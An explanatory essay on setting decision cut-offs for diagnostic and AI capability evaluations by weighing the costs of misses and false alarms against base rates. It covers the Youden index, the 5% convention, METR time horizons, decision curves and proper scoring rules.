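Researchers often choose a cut-off by a default method that ignores costs. But any cut-off is the right one for some combination of costs and base rate, so we can work out which combinations would justify a default. The table applies two common defaults to test 1's scores at a base rate of 10%. A negative figure means that a developer who acted on the result would do worse than one who never ran the test.

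| Default | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Cost ratio for which it is right | Safeguard | Delay | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden index | 85.6% | 14.4% | 9 | −0.66 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| 5% false-positive rate | 68.4% | 5.0% | 2.6 | −2.28 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and its users choose the cut-off that maximises it, which is where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. The original paper presented the index as treating the two errors as equally undesirable, but Smits showed that this is true only if half the population has the disease. The index gives the right cut-off when the cost ratio equals (1 − p)/p or, equivalently, when the action threshold equals the base rate. For the safeguard, the delay and cancelling, the base rate would have to be 1%, 20% and 50% respectively.

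Smits gives an example with 120 people and three possible cut-offs. If 25% of them have the disease, using the index means counting one miss as equal to three false alarms. If 75% have it, one false alarm counts as much as three misses. Yet the index selects the same cut-off in both cases. Smits allows that the index can suit a health system. When a disease is rare, a positive screening test may lead only to a doctor's appointment, so a miss is much worse than a false alarm. When it is common, a positive result may lead to an invasive procedure, so false alarms matter more. But the relative harm of the two errors would match the base rate exactly only by coincidence, and Smits advises against using the index by default.

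Machine learning has the same default under another name. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tried 99 cut-offs and chose the one with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. This rule selects the same cut-off as the Youden index. If 5% of the images on a website were made by AI, the rule would treat one undetected AI image as being as bad as 19 false accusations against human artists. Many websites would consider a false accusation the worse error. The paper notes that the best cut-off in practice may depend on the costs of the two errors.

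A Youden cut-off can also hide the value of a good test. In *When “Positive” and “Negative” Aren’t Enough*, the doctor who blogs as thediagnosticdetective discusses a blood test for tuberculosis with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 72% at its Youden cut-off. In the study's patients, a positive result meant a 51% probability of tuberculosis and a negative one meant 6%. The blogger would order a sputum test in either case, so the blood test changed nothing. Suppose doctors skip the sputum test when the probability of tuberculosis is below 1%, and start treatment without waiting for the sputum result when it is above 60%. The blogger estimates that using two blood-test cut-offs, set to match those probabilities, would change the immediate management of 64% of patients.

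That estimate is probably too high, even apart from its approximate data. The blog places the lower cut-off so that the patients below it have an average probability of 1%. Patients just below the cut-off would then have a probability above 1% and should still have the sputum test. The upper cut-off has the same problem in reverse. Each cut-off should be the score at which an individual patient's probability reaches the threshold.

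The 5% false-positive rate comes from significance testing in science. On test 1's curve, it corresponds to a required likelihood ratio of 3.45. A 5% rate would be right for cancelling if the base rate were about 22%, for the delay if it were 7%, and for the safeguard if it were only 0.3%. These figures also depend on d′, so 5% implies different costs for a better or worse test.

Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, use this reasoning to question arguments on both sides of the debate over the 5% convention. Some philosophers have argued that 5% is too strict when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but that depends on the base rate. For a test with a d′ of 2, 5% is the best false-alarm rate if about 2.7% of the hypotheses are true. If false hypotheses outnumber true ones by six to one and a false alarm is twice as bad as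 a miss, 5% is too lenient, and the best rate for the same test is about 1.2%.

Their figures for lead poisoning show that the best false-alarm rate can be far from 5%. In a 1991 estimate, a false positive cost $105 more than a true negative, and a miss cost $1,798 more than a correct diagnosis. At the base rate of 12%, these costs gave a required likelihood ratio of 0.43. A test as good as test 1 should therefore raise false alarms on about 25% of the people without lead poisoning.

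Another default cut-off is 50%, which software often uses when it reports a probability instead of a score. If that probability already accounts for the base rate, 50% is right at any base rate, but only when the two errors are equally bad. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on how security staff sort alerts about possible attacks, replaces 50% with the formula for the action threshold.

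METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Whether a model's chance of success is high enough to give it a task depends on how much a failure costs relative to what a success gains. A 50% chance is enough if the two are equal. METR (2026) warns that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, which implies that a failure costs at least 49 times what a success gains.

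A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 70 minutes at 80%, with wide margins of error on both. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50% level arbitrary. For delegating work, any level is arbitrary, including 80% or 99%, until someone specifies the cost of failure. The choice matters less for tracking progress, because METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80%. A 99% horizon would be hard to measure. METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

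For dangerous capabilities, a cut-off of 50% success can be too high, because an attacker who loses little by failing can try again. If attempts were independent, a 10% chance of success per attempt would become a 90% chance of at least one success after 22 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would mainly help an attacker with that last third. An evaluator should therefore find out which tasks a model can sometimes do, as well as its average success rate.

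### When to ignore the test

Sometimes the best cut-off is so extreme that almost every model falls on the same side of it. Suppose missing a dangerous model is 10,000 times as bad as adding a needless safeguard, and the base rate is 10%. The best cut-off for test 1 then gives a positive result for almost 99% of harmless models. The test is worth only 0.005, which is less than any realistic cost of running it, so the developer should add the safeguard to every model without testing. Kaivanto interprets weak versions of the precautionary principle as describing this kind of case, in which the expected costs are so unequal that regulators should act without waiting for better evidence. When the imbalance is reversed, they should let the activity go ahead.

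A poor test has the same effect at much less extreme costs. If d′ were 0.5 instead of 2.12, the best cut-off for the original safeguard decision would clear only about three in every million harmless models. If d′ were zero, every score would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the decision would depend entirely on the costs and the base rate. Kaivanto suggests that people who have lost all trust in the science are in this position. Each group then acts on its own view of the costs, and more data of the same kind will not make them agree.

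A better test can therefore lead to more missed dangerous models. A developer with a very poor test should add the safeguard to every model, and will then miss no dangerous ones. With test 1, the same developer should accept a miss rate of 1.4%, because it can now leave the safeguard off enough harmless models to justify the misses.

### When the base rate changes

The base rate affects the required likelihood ratio as directly as the costs do. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with tuberculosis, using a 1971 estimate that one missed case was as bad as 400 false alarms. They apply that cost ratio to three populations and assume a test with a d′ of 1.

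| Population | Base rate | Required likelihood ratio | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.0 | about 2% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 2.1 | about 10% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | about 78% |

At the best cut-off for the United States, the test would catch only about one case in seven, even though a miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. At the best cut-off for Lusaka, it would catch 96%. The harms of these errors probably differ between the two places too, but the example holds them constant to isolate the effect of the base rate.

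Using one cut-off for everyone therefore amounts to valuing people differently. Kaivanto and Steel report that tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. Using the general population's cut-off for prisoners would be right only if a missed case in a prisoner were as bad as about 23 false alarms, instead of 400. The people who set the cut-off may not have intended this, but it would still harm prisoners.

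An AI developer has the same problem over time, because a dangerous capability may become more likely with each new model. The best cut-off for the delay on test 1's scale is 66 points at a base rate of 1%, 54 at 10% and 48 at 30%. Suppose a developer writes 54 into its policy while the base rate is 10%. A model that scores 50 then has a 9% probability of having the capability, which is below the 20% at which the developer should delay, so releasing it is right. If the base rate rises to 30%, a model with the same score has a 27% probability of having the capability and should be delayed, but the policy would still allow its release.

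## Putting figures on false alarms and misses

Every cut-off depends on a cost ratio, and the ratios used for test 1 were assumptions. Estimated ratios are uncommon even in medicine. Kaivanto and Steel cite a search of the medical literature from 1976 to 1997 that found only 14 articles using such a ratio with an ROC curve.

### From a named action to a range

An estimate has to start with a specific action, such as "delaying the release by two months while staff add safeguards", because nobody could work out the cost of "responding to the risk". According to Kaivanto, much of the writing on precaution discusses when to take precautions without specifying which ones. Naming the action also shows where its benefit, B, comes from. A delay in which nothing changes only postpones the harm, so most of B comes from what staff can do in those two months.

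The next step is to list everyone who gains or loses. Suppose a needless delay would cost the developer $3–8 million in revenue, and would cost users $2–7 million in benefits they go without. C is then between $5 million and $15 million, with a best guess of $10 million. If the capability is present, the delay would prevent harm to the public worth between $30 million and $200 million, with a best guess of $50 million. It would still cost $10 million, so B is $40 million and L is 4, as assumed earlier. When an action costs the same whether or not the condition is present, the action threshold simplifies to

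$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of the action}}{\text{harm it prevents}}.$$

The best guesses give a threshold of 10/50, or 20%, and the extremes give anything from 2.5% (5/200) to 50% (15/30). Better cost estimates would hardly ever change the decision, because test 1 leaves the probability at either 2.4% or 47%. The developer should release the model after a negative result wherever the threshold falls in that range, and delay it after a positive one unless the true threshold is above 47%.

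People estimating costs can easily leave out those that fall on others. Kaivanto and Steel reproduce the full figures behind the 1991 estimate for lead poisoning. The indirect costs are based on human capital, roughly lost earning power.

| Result | Medical costs | Indirect costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | $1,463 | $2,898 | $4,361 |
| False negative | $63 | $6,096 | $6,159 |
| False positive | $168 | $0 | $168 |
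| True negative | $63 | $0 | $63 |

B is 6,159 − 4,361 = $1,798 and C is 168 − 63 = $105, so L is about 17. Counting only medical costs would make B −$1,400, because treating a patient costs more than missing the disease. An insurer who paid only the medical bills would therefore save money by not testing for lead poisoning. The figure of zero for the indirect costs of a false positive is also doubtful. If a false alarm cost a family $100 in lost pay, L would fall to about 9.

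Actions can also have harmful side effects. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Side effects raise C and lower B, since they occur whether or not the action was needed. If the two-month delay had side effects that did $5 million of harm, C would be 15, B would be 35, and the action threshold would rise from 20% to 30%.

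Reversibility mostly affects B, the cost of a miss. A developer who can withdraw a model soon after release limits the harm of a miss, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. Someone who waits can still go ahead later, perhaps with better evidence. An irreversible release gives up that option, so Kaivanto adds the option's value to B. The economists Arrow and Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wilderness. Stopping can be irreversible too. If a paused project loses its staff to competitors, that loss is part of C, the cost of a false alarm.

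False alarms make people less likely to respond to later alarms. In 2010 a gas blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, cite a New York Times report that the crew had silenced the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at night. They suggest that silencing it may have added to the deaths.

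Lost attention can add a lot to C. Suppose each needless safeguard makes staff two percentage points less likely to act on the next true positive. For the safeguard decision, where B was 99 and C was 1, this adds 0.02 × 99, or about 2, to C, so L falls from 99 to 33. For the delay, where B was 4, the same drop adds only 0.08. Lost attention matters most where misses are worst, which is also where people most readily accept frequent false alarms.

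### Asking for the ratio itself

People who can't put a money value on a miss may still be able to compare it with a needless action. An interviewer can ask, "How many needless delays would you accept to prevent one miss?" The answer is L. Starting with extreme figures and narrowing the range works best. Someone who would accept five needless delays but not 50 has an L between 5 and 50, which puts their action threshold between 2% and 17%.

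The interviewer can check the answer by asking a second question, "How probable would the capability have to be before you delayed the release?" Someone who answered 20 to the first question should say about 5%. If they say 20%, which implies an L of 4, one of the answers is wrong. They may have been thinking of all the harm the capability could do, when the delay would prevent only part of it. The interviewer should then describe exactly what the delay would achieve and ask both questions again.

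The interviewer should also specify whose interests to count. The estimate that one missed case of tuberculosis is as bad as 400 false alarms came from questions about a physician's own attitudes. According to Kaivanto and Steel, the things the physician had to value included the benefit to the patient and to society, but also the physician's own self-esteem, reputation with colleagues and professional fee. The figure of 400 therefore combines the interests of the patient and the physician, and nobody can tell from the ratio alone how much each contributed.

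### What people will pay for a warning

Another approach is to let people choose between tests and infer L from their choices. An experiment by Ugarov and colleagues suggests this would work badly. They recruited 207 people, mostly students at the University of Arkansas, in two waves in 2021 and 2025. Each subject had $25 and faced a random draw of a black or white ball. A black ball cost the subject $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection. The paper uses L for the $20 loss, but in the terms used here C is $5, B is $15 (the $20 saved minus the $5 paid), and the cost ratio is 3. A subject who cared only about average winnings should therefore have paid for protection when the probability of a black ball was above 25%.

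Subjects could also get a warning signal from a cartoon gremlin chosen at random from a small group. Some gremlins told the truth, some always said the ball was black, which caused false alarms, and some always said it was white, which caused misses. Subjects knew how many of each kind were in the group and the probability of a black ball, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%. They then bid up to $5 for the signal. Whether they got it depended on a random price, so their best strategy was to bid what the signal was worth to them.

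Each kind of error should lower a bid by an amount that depends on the base rate. As long as the signal is still worth having, raising the false-positive rate reduces its value by (1 − p)C times the increase, and raising the miss rate reduces it by pB times the increase. With the experiment's figures, adding ten percentage points to each error rate should have had these effects.

| Probability of a black ball | Ten points more false alarms | Ten points more misses |
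|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$0.45 | −$0.15 |
| 20% | −$0.40 | −$0.30 |
| 30% | −$0.35 | −$0.45 |
| 50% | −$0.25 | −$0.75 |

At a base rate of 10%, false alarms should have affected bids three times as much as misses, and at 50% the reverse. But bids responded almost equally to the two error rates at every base rate. When black balls were rare (10% or 20%), subjects overpaid by an average of $0.61 for signals whose only errors were false alarms. One such signal, which gave a false alarm a third of the time, was worth nothing at a base rate of 10%.

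The paper's introduction also reports that people overpay for poor signals and underpay for good ones. The averages support this only weakly. Bids for perfect signals were $0.26 too low, which could easily be chance, and bids for signals with both kinds of error were $0.42 too high, which is significant only at the 10% level. Regressions give better evidence. For every extra dollar that misses were expected to cost, the gap between the bid and the signal's value grew by 29 cents, so bids did not fall enough as signals got worse. The figure for false alarms was 42 cents, but its margin of error included zero. Bids also varied widely, and only 22% were within 50 cents of the signal's value.

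Ugarov and colleagues think that many subjects didn't distinguish between the two kinds of liar. The best evidence comes from groups containing honest gremlins and gremlins that always said "black". If a gremlin from such a group said "white", it had to be honest, so the ball was certainly white. Yet subjects put the probability of a black ball at 21% on average, and 28% paid for protection, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were honest. When asked to explain their choices, 70 subjects mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins. Attitudes to risk explained part of the pattern in the bids, but not why subjects responded almost equally to the two error rates.

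The same subjects did better when they had no signal and simply decided whether to pay for protection. The share who paid rose from 13% when the risk was 10% to 70% when it was 30%, and about 70% of subjects made choices consistent with a single threshold. Students playing for small sums may not behave like a company's safety board, but the results suggest asking the board at what probability it would act and calculating the best test from its answer. If the board chose between tests directly, it might add the two error rates together and prefer the test with the smaller total.

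### Whether evaluators can leave costs to others

This suggests that evaluators can measure error rates and leave the costs to decision-makers. The argument from inductive risk, however, is that evaluators cannot avoid judgements about costs. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists accept and reject hypotheses in their ordinary work. Because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they must decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

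In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas also argues against keeping values out of science. Kaivanto and Steel explain that she extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion, such as whether to classify an ambiguous tissue sample as malignant. AI evaluators face similar choices, such as whether to count a half-finished cyberattack as a success and how many attempts to give the model. Counting the half-finished attack as a failure makes a miss more likely, whatever cut-off the developer uses afterwards.

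The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. This suits AI evaluations because one result may inform several decisions with different thresholds. Reporting a capability as "absent" applies one threshold to all of them. If the developer is instead told there is a 3% probability that the capability is present, it can add a safeguard and still release on time. Kaivanto argues that if all scientists and policy-makers worked this way, nobody would need a precautionary principle to correct for science's fixed 5% convention.

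In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who only give advice, partly by generalising Rudner's assumption about the form their reports must take. For example, an adviser who has to rate a risk as low, medium or high must decide whether rating it too low would be worse than rating it too high.

Jeffrey's reply seems right about the verdict but incomplete about the work that leads up to it. Evaluators can let others set the threshold for action, but someone still has to score the half-finished attack. Evaluators can at least disclose how they scored it and show how much a different score would change the result.

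Kaivanto and Steel point out that the argument from inductive risk is incomplete, because the costs of error can't determine how much evidence is enough unless the base rate is also known. Raising the base rate from 1% to 10% lowers the required likelihood ratio as much as making a miss 11 times as bad. As the base rate approaches zero, it outweighs any finite change in the costs. Yet they found that philosophers writing on inductive risk had hardly discussed base rates. Douglas mentions prior probabilities only in a footnote in her 2009 book, where she doubts that Bayesian methods are useful when people dispute both the priors and the strength of the evidence. People certainly dispute both for dangerous AI capabilities. But leaving out the base rate doesn't settle the dispute, because anyone who sets a cut-off from costs alone has implicitly assumed one.

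### Precaution and innovation as claims about costs

Political arguments about AI often appeal to general principles instead of estimates. Under the best-known precautionary principle, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Since 2013, an industry group in Europe has promoted an innovation principle, under which EU institutions should fully assess how any proposed rule would affect innovation.

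Kaivanto argues that these weak versions are compatible because both are claims about costs. They cover the two extremes of the cost ratio, where regulators should act without waiting for better evidence, restricting an activity at one extreme and allowing it at the other. He calls the range in between an amber light, where regulators should "wait and monitor".

How much worse one error must be than the other to justify ignoring a test depends on how good the test is. Suppose regulators ignore a test when its best cut-off would clear fewer than 1% of harmless models or catch fewer than 1% of dangerous ones. With test 1 and a base rate of 10%, they should restrict every model if a miss is more than about 11,800 times as bad as a needless restriction, and allow every model if a needless restriction is more than about 146 times as bad as a miss. With a much poorer test (d′ = 0.5), they should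 restrict every model if a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a needless restriction, and allow every model if it is less than 2.5 times as bad. Two people who agree on how bad each error is can therefore support different principles because they disagree about how good the tests are.

In Kaivanto's model, the test result should determine the decision in the range in between, and a high enough score should lead to immediate action. "Wait and monitor" is therefore a misleading name for that range. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is likely to arrive soon and little harm will happen in the meantime.

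Stronger versions of the two principles do conflict. Kaivanto quotes one under which regulators would prevent an activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur", which requires the probability of damage to be zero. He describes an American think tank's version of the innovation principle as its mirror image. Neither version accepts more of one error in exchange for less of the other, so no estimate of costs could reconcile them.

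### Whether anyone can estimate the costs for general-purpose AI

Kaivanto doubts that his method works for general-purpose models. Their uses are open-ended, and their users include careless and malicious people, so he argues that nobody can list all the interventions and the costs of error for each. He concludes that regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, suit particular applications of a general-purpose model but not the model itself.

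His advice to consider one intervention at a time makes the problem smaller. A developer deciding whether to block certain biology questions doesn't need to know everything people might do with the model. C depends on how many harmless users would be refused and how much they would lose as a result, and the developer can measure part of this in a trial. B depends on the harm people could do with the blocked answers. That is much harder to estimate, but it is much narrower than all possible misuse.

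The developer doesn't need a unique figure either, although Kaivanto objects that the costs "cannot be uniquely identified". For the two-month delay, the highest threshold was twenty times the lowest, and the decision was still clear after almost any result. A developer who declines to estimate the costs still makes a judgement about them. Releasing a model that has a 10% chance of a dangerous capability, for example, means acting as if one miss were less bad than nine needless delays.

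His objection is much stronger when the decision is whether to allow a model at all, because B would then include every harm the model might do, even those nobody has thought to test for. It is also stronger when a developer can combine several measures. Kaivanto notes that the cost of a combination may not equal the sum of its parts' costs, and five possible safeguards can be combined in 31 ways. The claim therefore seems too strong for a single safeguard or a short delay, but about right for approving or banning a whole model.

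### Catastrophes and values people refuse to trade

Some people regard the worst outcomes as infinitely bad. If B were infinite, the action threshold would be zero, so the developer would have to act in every case. Testing would be pointless because no result could rule the capability out completely. But if acting could also lead to a catastrophe, for instance because a delay let a less careful competitor release first, both choices would risk an infinite loss and the developer would have no way to compare them.

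Assigning a catastrophe a large but finite cost doesn't necessarily make the action threshold tiny. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a model with the capability has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, and a delay would halve that chance. Delaying such a model then prevents an expected $500 million of harm. If the delay costs $10 million, it is worthwhile when the probability that the model has the capability is above 2%. But nobody knows the true chance that a model with the capability would cause a catastrophe. The threshold would be 0.2% if that chance were ten times higher and 20% if it were ten times lower. People who argue about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore disagree more about how likely the capability is to cause one.

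Others refuse to make the comparison at all. They hold what psychologists call protected values, which they won't trade for any amount of anything else. Kaivanto gives the example of a person who believes no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. Such values violate the continuity axiom of decision theory, under which a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is always worth accepting for some benefit.

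It may help to ask these people for a limit on risk instead of a value for the harm. Someone who won't put a value on an epidemic may still agree that a developer shouldn't release a model if the chance that it would help cause one is above 1%. That limit implies an L of 99. Others can then see what would be given up to meet the limit and argue for a different one. If the person insists on a limit of zero, no evaluation can help, and the disagreement is about whether to build the model at all.

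### Who should set the ratio

The people who make a decision often bear only part of its costs. Suppose the developer bears $8 million of the $10 million cost of the two-month delay, but only $10 million of the $50 million harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its action threshold is then 8/10, or 80%, instead of 20%. It would release the model even after a positive result on test 1, because the probability would still be only 47%. The test is therefore worth nothing to the developer, who has to pay for it, although it is worth $2.3 million when everyone's costs count.

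The cost of a false alarm can also fall on people other than the decision-maker. Ugarov and colleagues point out that the health system may absorb the cost of treating healthy patients, and that taxpayers pay when firefighters must respond to every automatic alarm. A regulator may similarly underweight false alarms if the public blames it for disasters but never notices the benefits that its delays prevented. Moving the decision from a developer to a regulator could therefore replace a ratio that is too low with one that is too high.

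Kaivanto and Steel suggest working backwards from a cut-off to see whether it reflects the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital, the insurer or the health system. They leave the question of whose costs should count to moral philosophy. Kaivanto doubts that society can agree on the figures, because opposing interest groups will contest them.

Different groups can still supply the parts they know best. A developer knows most about what a delay would cost it, but it has a reason to exaggerate, so an outsider should check the figure. The public bears most of the harm of a miss, so a body that answers to the public should have the final say on B. Everyone should commit to a ratio before seeing the result, because it is easy to find reasons for a different one afterwards.

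People may not need to agree fully on how much worse a miss is than a needless delay. If one group thinks a miss is as bad as four needless delays and another thinks it is as bad as 20, their action thresholds are 20% and 4.8%. They will disagree about whether to delay a model only if the probability that it has the capability is between those figures. At a base rate of 10%, the two groups would agree on the decision after either result on test 1.

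## Comparing tests when the costs are uncertain

People who disagree about costs may also disagree about which test to run. Suppose a developer can replace test 1 with test 2, which has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.50. At a base rate of 10%, test 1 classifies 89% of models correctly and test 2 classifies 55% correctly. Test 2 is still better for some cost ratios, and the developer can work out which ones without settling on a single ratio.

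### Net benefit and the decision curve

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to compare medical tests and prediction models over a range of action thresholds. It scores each test by its net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all cases}} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{all cases}} \times \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}.$$

The weight on false positives equals C/B, so net benefit is the expected gain over never acting, in units of B. For the delay, the weight is 1/4, so test 1 has a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.09/4 = 0.0575. Multiplying this by B = 4 gives the 0.23 that test 1 was worth for this decision.

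A useful test has to beat two strategies that need no test. The first is to act on no models, which has a net benefit of zero by definition. The second is to act on every model, which catches all the dangerous ones but also means acting on all the harmless ones.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Net benefit at p* = 1% (safeguard) | Net benefit at p* = 20% (delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on none | 90% | 0 | 0 |
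| Act on all | 10% | 0.0909 | −0.1250 |
| Test 1 | 89% | 0.0791 | 0.0575 |
| Test 2 | 55% | 0.0935 | −0.0145 |

Test 2 is best for the safeguard and test 1 is best for the delay. For the delay, test 2 is worse than releasing every model untested. The most accurate strategy in the table is to act on no models, which is correct for the 90% that are harmless.

Small differences in net benefit can matter a great deal when the action threshold is low. Test 2's lead over acting on all is only 0.0025, but each unit of net benefit is one B, which for the safeguard is worth 99 needless safeguards. The lead is therefore equivalent to avoiding 0.25 of a needless safeguard per model. Among 1,000 models, test 2 spares 450 harmless ones the safeguard and misses two dangerous ones.

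A decision curve plots net benefit against the action threshold, with one line for each strategy. At a base rate of 10%, the highest line changes three times:

| Action threshold | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.44% | Act on all |
| 0.44% to 4.8% | Test 2 |
| 4.8% to 47% | Test 1 |
| Above 47% | Act on none |

The developer therefore needs to know only roughly where the threshold lies. One group thought a missed delay was as bad as four needless ones, which gave a threshold of 20%, and the other thought it was as bad as 20, which gave 4.8%. Test 1 is clearly better for the first group. The two lines cross exactly at the second group's threshold, so that group loses nothing by accepting test 1.

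The crossing points depend on the base rate. If 30% of models had the capability, test 2 would beat test 1 at any threshold below about 16%. The lines are also only as reliable as the data behind them. A prediction model looks too good when researchers score it on the cases they used to build it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) added a correction for this and confidence intervals.

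### The costs hidden in common metrics

Most researchers compare tests by a single number instead of a curve. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that the usual metrics are all built from one quantity, which they call regret. It is the loss from a test's errors compared with perfect decisions:

$$R(p^*) = p^* \times \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{all cases}} + (1-p^*) \times \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{all cases}}.$$

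At any one threshold, the test with the lowest regret also has the highest net benefit. The metrics differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold, so researchers who choose a metric also choose a set of costs, even if they don't realise it.

| Metric | Weight on each threshold | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | All on 50% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| AUC (higher is better) | Set by the model's own scores | 0.85 | 0.74 |
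| Brier score (lower is better) | Equal from 0 to 100% | 0.062 | 0.082 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | Extra weight near 0 and 100% | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Test 1 scores best on all four metrics, so a developer who used any of them to choose a test for the safeguard decision would choose the wrong one.

Accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally, which is right only if the action threshold is 50%. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with prostate cancer, where treatment can cause erectile dysfunction and a missed cancer can kill. If treatment always prevented death, a 50% threshold would mean that the side effects of treatment were half as bad as dying.

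AUC, the area under the ROC curve, makes implicit assumptions about costs even though it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Hand showed in 2009 that, when a model's scores are accurate probabilities, AUC amounts to an average of regret in which those scores serve as the thresholds. A model that gives most patients a risk of about 3% is therefore judged mostly at thresholds of about 3%, and a rival with different scores is judged at different thresholds. Flores and colleagues object that the scores estimate how likely a disease is, not how bad it would be to miss it. For a test with only two possible results, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it ranks tests in the same order as the Youden index.

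The Brier score applies to tests that report a probability, and is the average squared difference between that probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. The figures in the table use each test's posteriors, which are 47% and 2.4% for test 1 and 18% and 0.4% for test 2. The Brier score is twice the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Half of that weight is on thresholds above 50%, where a needless action is worse than a miss, and few people would set the threshold for a safeguard that high.

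Log loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the test gave to the true outcome. It gives equal weight to equal ranges of the logarithm of the cost ratio, so thresholds from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 50% to 91%. It is the most sensitive of the four to rare but very costly errors. Test 1 still has the lower log loss, because the thresholds at which test 2 is better are a small part of what log loss averages over.

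Flores and colleagues had an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences to find out which metrics researchers use. The results below are for papers with a binary classifier (a model that sorts cases into two groups).

| Conference | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ICML (machine learning) | 55.8% | not above 25% |
| FAccT (fairness and accountability) | 61.3% | not above 25% |
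| CHIL (health) | 33.6% | 78.8% |

They report that fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules, which include the Brier score and log loss. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster can't improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true probability.

The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably about right, since the researchers found the same pattern with a stronger model and checked a handful of papers themselves. The count of Brier scores is less certain. The researchers instructed the model to look for them, but the list of metrics allowed in its final summary included only related metrics such as mean squared error, not the Brier score or net benefit. Flores and colleagues also claim that most of these papers concern decisions for which neither accuracy nor AUC is suitable. That depends on what people would use each classifier for, which the researchers left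 out of their summary because it was harder to determine with the model.

### Averaging over plausible costs only

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, object that the Brier score can rank tests in the wrong order for patients. Their example is cancer surgery, where surgeons must decide whether to remove nearby lymph nodes. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Removing them is fairly safe, but missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so the threshold should be low. A threshold of 5% gives these results:

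| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 50% | 95% | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Operate on all | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.158 |
| Operate on none | 0% | 100% | 0.20 | 0 |

The specific test has the best Brier score, and operating on nobody scores far better than operating on everybody. By net benefit, the sensitive test ranks first and the specific test ranks below operating on everybody. These Brier scores treat a positive result as a probability of 100% and a negative one as 0%, which exaggerates the gap between the two tests. Using the posteriors narrows the gap, but the specific test still has the better score, 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive test.

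Flores and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the range of thresholds. If doctors agree that the threshold is between 5% and 20%, the average should cover only that range. They derive a simple way to calculate it. For a range from a to b, raise every probability below a to a and lower every probability above b to b, an operation called clipping. If s is the reported probability and y is the truth (1 or 0), then

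$$\text{average regret} = \frac{\text{mean of } (y-\text{clip}(s))^2 \;-\; \text{mean of } (y-\text{clip}(y))^2}{2(b-a)}.$$

(The paper's main text omits the 2, which appears in its appendix, but this doesn't affect rankings.) When they rescored Assel and colleagues' example over 5–20%, the sensitive test scored 0.12 and the specific test 0.18, so the tests were now in the right order.

Their rerun is less convincing for the prediction models in the same example. The model they label well calibrated has a worse ordinary Brier score (0.17) than one that underestimates risk (0.15). That should be impossible with a million simulated cases, and in the original paper the well-calibrated model scores best, at 0.139. The simulation may contain an error, but such an error wouldn't affect the formula or the results for the two tests.

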